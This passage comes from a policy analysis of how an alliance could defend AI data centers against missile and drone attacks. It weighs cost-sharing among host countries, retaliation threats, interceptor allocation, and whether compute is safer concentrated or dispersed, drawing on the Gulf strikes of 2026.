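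| Backups in another country | Storage and network capacity | They save data but not chips |
| Building standards | Modest for new sites, higher for old ones | They limit damage but may not withstand a direct hit |

Backups have the best evidence, because they spared most of Amazon's Gulf customers a permanent loss of data. The case for threat reports rests on expert opinion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important priority in AI security.

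Giving every host the same protection should also cause little displacement between them. If the chance of success halves at every host, A remains the adversary's best target. The adversary could still switch to a refinery or to another form of attack.

### What the excluded host can do

Two units at A and one at B make the alliance safer but C less safe. Without any defenses, the adversary would have attacked A, and C would have lost nothing. With these defenses, B and C tie as the best targets. If the adversary is equally likely to choose either, C's expected loss rises from zero to 12, while A's falls from 80 to zero. Bier remarks that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of a successful defensive strategy, but that is unlikely to reassure C's government.

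C can respond in several ways. It can demand a unit of its own, but a fourth unit at C would leave the adversary's best gain at 24 and shift the attack to B. It can refuse to host, because if the data center brings C benefits worth 10, the expected loss of 12 outweighs them unless someone compensated C for the difference. Or it can make a deal with the adversary. If the adversary valued good relations with C at even 5, its net gain from attacking C would fall to 19, making B the only best target and doubling B's expected loss from 12 to 24.

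Gulf governments have made terms with Iran for reasons that go beyond data centers. Iran's attacks on infrastructure in the UAE stopped after the two countries restored flights and trade. ACLED expects Saudi Arabia to follow, partly because the Gulf states are frustrated with what they see as weakening American guarantees. A host that makes terms may also accept limits on what the patron can run in its data centers, so the patron could lose some of the computing it meant to protect.

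Leaving a host undefended does not always bring more attacks on it. Oman has the least advanced medium- and long-range air defenses of the Gulf states, according to Middle East Eye, yet Iran attacked it least, probably for diplomatic reasons. A patron should therefore use the adversary's aims to estimate each host's risk before promising compensation to every undefended ally.

### How a patron could answer the complaint

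**Mobile reserves.** A patron can hold some units back and send them wherever an attack seems likely. In the example, one mobile unit that always arrived in time would hold the adversary to 40, compared with 48 for a unit fixed at A. But it must arrive before more than 80 percent of attacks to do better than the fixed unit, which is plausible when a crisis builds over weeks but not when missiles arrive without warning. A reserve also cannot defend two places at once, and the shift of interceptors from Europe to the Gulf left a gap in Europe's defenses.

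If a patron keeps its list of defended sites secret from everyone outside its government, including the hosts, an adversary cannot simply avoid those sites. But a missile battery is visible to its host and to satellites, so it is easier to hide how many interceptors each launcher holds than where the launchers are. Secrecy also hurts allies, because a host that does not know whether it is protected cannot decide sensibly whether to buy its own defenses.

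The hosts that benefit can pay those that bear the risk. In the example, A could pay 12 each to B and C and still be 56 better off than if nobody had defenses. The payments could take the form of insurance against attacks. Bier notes that insurers cover many sites, so they care more about total losses than a single owner does and have less reason to pay for defenses that only move an attack to another site. But insurance money does not replace chips that are in short supply, and hosts that contribute to a common budget may demand equal protection in return, as American states did.

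**Retaliation on behalf of every host.** A patron can threaten retaliation on behalf of another host without moving any launchers. Bier treats expected retaliation as part of the attacker's opportunity cost and suggests that raising this cost may work better than hardening when there are too many targets to defend. Some defense still helps, because it allows a much less credible threat to deter. In the example, with an outside option worth 30 and no defenses, the adversary attacks A unless it expects to lose more than 50 from retaliation. With one unit at A and one at B, an expected loss of a little over 10 is enough to deter it. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, the adversary must therefore think the patron more than 50 percent likely to retaliate when there are no defenses, but only a little more than 10 percent likely when A and B have one unit each.

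Bier and colleagues found that the best amount of defense can rise and then fall as this opportunity cost increases. A small increase can make defense more worthwhile, because modest protection may then be enough to prevent an attack. When the opportunity cost is high, attacks are unlikely and the patron can spend less, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

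A threat has no downside until an adversary tests it. If the patron does nothing when an adversary attacks C, its promises to A and B also become less credible. If it responds, it may end up in a war over its least valuable site. The threat also does little to deter covert attacks or a state already at war with the patron.

### What the United States has promised

American defense commitments vary widely among the countries that host data centers. The North Atlantic Treaty, which covers Norway, Finland and Canada, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, although each member decides what action to take. Separate treaties with Japan and South Korea cover armed attacks on territory under their control. The 2023 agreement with Bahrain is weaker and commits the two governments to meet at once to consult if Bahrain comes under attack. The United States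 has called the UAE a major defense partner, a status that does not include a pledge to defend it.

An executive order that President Trump signed in September 2025 comes closest to a promise to protect infrastructure. It says the United States will regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military measures. Data centers could count as critical infrastructure, but a later president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

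None of these commitments names data centers. A pledge to defend a country's territory covers the buildings on it, so a treaty ally does not strictly need a pledge that mentions them, and a government could also give private assurances. The omission matters more for hosts without a treaty and for attacks short of open war. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of critical AI assets as the most important priority.

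Five months after Trump signed the order on Qatar, Iran fired 270 missiles and drones at the country in the first weeks of the war. The promise may have failed to deter Iran because Iran was already under American attack and had little more to fear, so the attacks are weaker evidence of whether the same promise would work in peacetime.

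## Should compute be gathered in defended places or spread out?

A patron that cannot defend every host could ask its allies to move their chips to a few places it can defend. The UAE seems to be doing the opposite within its own borders. It had planned a single 5 GW campus covering about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times.

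Emirati officials began the review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. The original site is near an air base that hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Reuters' sources expect the first phase, the 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, to go ahead with better protection against air attacks. The rest would probably go to several other locations. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and putting some buildings underground. They may store the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

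G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details. This is consistent with the sources' account, since they also expect the first phase to go ahead. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and deadlines. The redesign may not be settled, because in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a 5 GW campus.

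### Forty interceptors and three layouts

The UAE's choice may not suit an alliance, because the UAE controls all of its own interceptors, while allies usually control theirs separately. Suppose an alliance has 40 interceptors and compute worth 100. Each interceptor stops one weapon, and any weapon that gets through destroys the site it targets.

If the alliance gathers all the compute at one site, the site survives an attack by 30 weapons unharmed, but 41 weapons destroy everything.

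If the alliance spreads the compute over four countries, each host has ten interceptors and compute worth 25. The interceptors cannot protect neighboring hosts, so the adversary needs only 11 weapons to destroy one site. With 30 weapons it can destroy two sites, for a loss of 50, and with 41 it can destroy three, for a loss of 75.

Now suppose one area defense covers all four sites, so any interceptor can protect any site, and the defender sees where each weapon is heading before firing. If 50 weapons arrive, divided as evenly as possible, two sites face 13 each and two face 12. The defender can save three sites with 37 interceptors, so the alliance loses only 25.

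The table shows the loss when the adversary divides its weapons in the most damaging way.

| Weapons | One site, 40 interceptors | Four countries, 10 interceptors each | Four sites under one area defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 41 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 55 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 83 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 164 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Four separately defended hosts lose more than the single site in any attack of 11 to 40 weapons, and less only in an attack of 41 to 43. The area defense never does worse than the single site, and the adversary needs four times as many weapons to destroy everything because it must send 41 to each site. Spreading compute therefore helps if one defense covers all the sites, but it can hurt if it divides the interceptors among separate defenses.

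The UAE's network would resemble the last column if the country's air defenses could reach every site. If each site had to rely on its own battery, the network would be closer to the middle column. Data centers spread over several Gulf states that each keep their own interceptors would also be closer to the middle column.

### Giving up one site to save three

The defender in the last column uses a preferential defense, giving up the fourth site to save the other three. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, contrast this with subtractive defense, in which the defender tries to destroy as many incoming weapons as possible, or the most dangerous ones.

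Both approaches can stop the same number of weapons but lead to very different losses. Against the even attack by 50 weapons, a defender that protects three sites uses 37 interceptors there and fires the other three at weapons heading for the fourth. It stops 40 weapons and loses 25. A defender that fires at 40 of the 50 weapons at random also stops 40, but the ten that get through will probably include at least one for every site, so its expected loss is about 96.

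Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that a defender firing all its interceptors at once lets the fewest weapons through, on average, if it divides the interceptors as evenly as possible among the incoming weapons. This rule works well when each weapon does separate damage, but it can work poorly when a single hit destroys a whole site.

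Much of the research on preferential defense was about protecting nuclear missiles. Bracken and Brooks (1983), in *Attack and Defense of ICBMs Deceptively Based*, simulated an attack by 4,000 warheads on 200 missiles hidden among 1,000 shelters. The defender had 200 interceptors, each with a 95 percent chance of destroying a warhead. Eight missiles survived when each interceptor had to protect a particular missile, compared with 45 when the defender could watch the attack and then protect the missiles facing the fewest warheads. A more recent Atlantic Council report on deterring China and Russia together also mentions preferential defenses for American nuclear forces.

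A country that keeps 45 of its 200 nuclear missiles can still retaliate, which may be enough to deter the attack, but an alliance that keeps less than a quarter of its compute has lost most of what it wanted to protect. Preferential defense is therefore more useful for data centers when the attack is only slightly larger than the defenses can stop.

Preferential defense also requires the defender to know where each weapon is going. Hosein and Athans conclude that without this information, a subtractive defense is the best available. Defenders can usually predict where a ballistic missile will land, but a drone can change course on the way. Decoys make the choice harder, because a decoy that the defender cannot recognize uses up an interceptor just as a real weapon does. *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (Cunningham, 1989) therefore includes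 the defender's ability to recognize decoys in a model of preferential defense.

### Interceptors that miss

The calculation so far assumes that every interceptor hits its target. If each one has only an 80 percent chance of hitting, the single site has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 30 weapons. The defender can fire two interceptors at each of ten weapons and one at each of the other 20, but the site survives only if all 30 are intercepted.

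The table compares the expected loss from 30 weapons at the single site and in the four countries, again assuming the adversary divides its weapons to do the most damage.

| Assumption | One site | Four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors never miss | 0 | 50 |
| Interceptors hit 80 percent of the time | 99 | 70 |
| Same, but the defender can fire again at weapons it missed | 42 | 67 |
| Interceptors hit 80 percent of the time, and each weapon that gets through destroys only 5 | 22 | 50 |

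Gathering compute at a single site is worse in the second row. If the defender has to fire all its interceptors at once, the single site does as well as the four countries only when each interceptor has at least about a 96 percent chance of success. A second chance to fire makes the single site better again, because the defender can use its ten spare interceptors on whichever weapons are still coming. Slow drones are more likely than ballistic missiles to leave time for this.

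The last row assumes that each hit destroys a fixed amount of compute instead of a whole site, since one drone would not destroy a campus of 26 square kilometers. Under this assumption, gathering is better even with imperfect interceptors, because the adversary has to get past all 40 to do much damage. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf fell between these two cases. They did not destroy the data centers, but power cuts and water from fire suppression spread the damage. Whether gathering is safer therefore depends heavily on whether builders can keep damage in one part of a campus from disabling the rest.

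Small changes in the size of an attack can also change the best defense. In one of Hosein and Athans's cases, the defender has ten equally valuable sites and two interceptors for every incoming weapon, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time. When 12 weapons are heading for each site, the defender should protect all ten. With 13, it should protect six heavily and a seventh less heavily, and abandon the other three. Hosein and Athans also found that the number of interceptors must grow faster than the number of weapons to keep losses the same.

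### What a destroyed site is worth

In the example, destroying the single gathered site gains the adversary four times as much as destroying one of the four separate sites, but takes almost four times as many weapons. The adversary gains about 2.4 per weapon from the single site (100 divided by 41) and 2.3 from a separate one (25 divided by 11), so gathering barely changes its incentive. Under the area defense it can gain at most about 0.9 per weapon, by destroying two sites with 55 weapons. An adversary that could gain 1.5 per weapon elsewhere would attack the single site or the separate sites, but not the sites under the area defense.

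Concentrating compute in one place makes an attack more attractive if the compute is worth more together than spread out. This is most likely for training the largest models, because the chips must work closely together. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt. A rival trying to stop such a run would gain more from destroying the one campus that could host it than from destroying four smaller ones that could not.

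The UAE could spread its project out without giving up large training runs. Stargate UAE alone would provide a gigawatt. If the other 4 GW were split equally among four sites, each would be close in size to the largest data center on Epoch AI's list, which has 1,246 MW for its computers. The UAE would lose only the ability to run a training job that needs more than a gigawatt in one place.

Serving users does not require chips to be so close together, and it benefits more from spreading them out. If four equal sites normally use three-quarters of their capacity and one fails, the other three can take over all its work. Keeping that reserve means paying for chips that sit idle part of the time, and it covers only one failure. In the UAE, Iranian drones knocked out two of Amazon's three zones.

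Owners can also move work to another region. Amazon told customers to move their data out of the damaged Gulf regions and, as of mid-September, had set no date for completing repairs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Losing a site harms its users less than the example implies if another region has room for them, but its owner still loses the chips and the income. Moving is harder for customers that must keep data in the country. Russia's November decree, for example, allows the use of data centers abroad only temporarily and with official approval.

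### Putting data centers underground

Burial is the most expensive way to protect a site where compute is concentrated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which would add several years. The total cost of a leading project would rise to several hundred billion dollars, while 5 GW above ground would cost about $150 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt.

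Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be much harder than cooling a small bunker, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. That is a serious limitation while the record for the largest site doubles every seven months, which amounts to about elevenfold growth in two years. A project delayed by several years could be far too small by the time it opened.

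These estimates may be pessimistic because they support the paper's own theory, which assumes that states cannot protect their AI projects from sabotage. They also apply to enormous training sites. Smaller data centers already operate in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe, according to The Straits Times. The Emirati plan to put only the most sensitive data inside mountains is more realistic than burying 5 GW of data centers, since storing military records takes far less power and cooling than training a model.

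Burying a site does not protect it from hackers or dishonest employees, and the longer construction period gives saboteurs more time. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that trying to make huge AI sites invulnerable is dangerous. A rival might attack during construction because it feared losing its last chance to stop the project. They recommend that states reach formal understandings not to build such fortifications, and that large data centers be placed far from cities. Their warning is about projects meant to give one state a decisive lead, so it is less relevant to a data center that serves banks and hospitals.

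### What hosts would give up

If an alliance gathers its compute, some countries will lose data centers they worked hard to get. The UAE spent years persuading American officials to sell it advanced AI chips, and the Trump administration eventually gave it the same access as European countries, according to The Wall Street Journal. Asking the UAE to give up its data centers after Iran attacked it would probably look like a poor reward.

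G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes. American and Emirati officials had said that OpenAI would be the campus's first tenant and eventually take 20 percent of its capacity, or 1 GW. OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September, The Wall Street Journal reported. The risk of attack may already be driving customers away from the UAE, although the Journal did not establish why the deal had stalled.

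A host could keep some of the benefits of a data center without having one on its territory. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and the use of AI in the public sector, and that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE has already agreed to invest in American data centers in exchange for chips. An alliance could extend this arrangement by offering every host that gives up a data center a share of the defended site's income and a guaranteed amount of its computing.

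Users get faster answers from a data center close to them, but it does not have to be in the same country. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that the planned Emirati campus was supposed to offer quick responses to nearly half the world's population. If that is realistic, a few well-placed sites could serve most of an alliance without noticeably slower responses.

A share of the income would not give the host control. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. If those agencies used a data center in another country, that country's courts and police would have authority over the building, and its government could cut off the service.

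The patron would gain the most leverage if it gathered its allies' compute on its own territory. The United States has used its control over chip exports to get the UAE to cut its AI ties with China. But chips are hard to take back after delivery, so this leverage works mainly on future shipments. If the chips were in Texas, Washington could threaten to cut off a service the ally already depended on. Allies that expected this might build their own data centers anyway, or buy chips from China, and the patron would then have to defend a divided alliance.

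If the patron gathers compute in a few allied countries, those countries gain leverage over it and can ask for more protection or better terms. An adversary can also pressure them, as China might pressure Malaysia. The more compute an alliance has in one host country, the more it would lose if that pressure worked.

An area defense shared by several countries is politically difficult because it protects the most when it can leave one site undefended to protect three others. Inside the UAE, a single government makes that choice and bears the loss. Four allies would have to put their interceptors under a joint command and agree in advance that it could leave any of them undefended. Even if they promised to share the losses, each would have a strong reason to keep some interceptors at home, which would bring them closer to having four separate defenses.

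The United States already has most of the world's AI compute. Companies built it there without any alliance plan, so a patron could largely carry out this policy just by building at home and approving fewer projects abroad.

### Would the attacks stop?

If all the compute is at one site, an attack cannot move to another data center. In the earlier example, the data centers of hosts A, B and C are worth 100, 60 and 30 to the adversary. An attack's chance of success starts at 0.8, and each unit of defense halves it. If the alliance moves everything to A, that site is worth 190.

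| Units of defense | Adversary's best gain, three hosts | Adversary's gain, everything at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 152 |
| 1 | 48 | 76 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 9.5 |

With one unit of defense or none, gathering compute makes things worse, because the alliance has built a bigger target that it cannot protect. With two or more, the adversary's best gain is lower than if the alliance had divided the same units among three hosts. A patron that planned to gather compute would therefore need defenses in place before the chips arrived.

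Three units at A reduce the adversary's gain to 19. If its outside option is worth 30, it attacks something else. It would also do so if the patron divided three units among the hosts, because its best gain would then be 24. Gathering compute ends displacement between data centers, but it cannot make the outside option less attractive.

Gathering compute in a defended place can also create new targets nearby. Suppose that the power station serving A has no air defense, and that the alliance would lose 38, a fifth of the site's value, if the station were disabled. With a 0.8 chance of success, the adversary can expect to gain about 30 by attacking the power station, compared with 19 by attacking the data center. Defending the data center therefore achieves little unless the patron also defends its power supply.

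This is a concern in the UAE, where the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. An attack on the grid could interrupt the AI work and leave households without electricity. A site with its own power supply would spare households some of this risk. Vogt and Kollars mention a proposed 9 GW power station in Utah, with its own gas pipeline, for a data center campus, but the campus would then depend on that one station.

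Spreading the sites out reduces this problem if they draw on different power stations and data lines, but sites under one defensive umbrella can still share a grid. The sources who described the Emirati redesign to Reuters mentioned backup power and cooling, which would help a site keep working through a short power cut.

Undersea cables matter more when users are far from the chips. If Bahrain's banks relied on a data center in another country, an adversary could disrupt them by cutting the connection, without attacking the data center. Iranian state media included cables in their October warning about American infrastructure in the region. Vogt and Kollars suggest that China could try to restrict data traffic between Johor and Singapore, which provides logistical support to the American military. Local data centers give some protection against such a cutoff, so gathering compute in defended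 places protects the buildings but increases dependence on the cables.

An attack on chip factories would reduce the supply of new chips but would not stop data centers that are already running. That matters to a state that wants to slow a rival's AI development over several years. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories among the covert methods a state could use, and they note that Taiwan is central to chip production. If strong defenses at data centers led an adversary to attack factories there instead, that attack could do far more harm than the one it replaced. It would also carry a much greater risk of war, so a state looking for a low-risk way to put pressure on its rival would be unlikely to choose it.

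The most likely alternative targets may have nothing to do with AI. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes heavy Iranian fire at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in the Gulf. Iran's neighbors had lightly defended data centers at the time, so these attacks were not displaced from them, but they show that an adversary trying to cause economic harm has many other targets. If the UAE hardened its data centers, Iran could send the same drones to a hotel or an oil terminal.

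*UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Emirati authorities are also considering underground construction at Dubai's new main airport, so they seem to be preparing for attacks on infrastructure other than data centers. Whether the country benefits from moving an attack from a data center to an airport depends on how much harm each attack would do. Servers elsewhere can often replace a damaged data center, at least for a while, but an attack on an airport could kill passengers.
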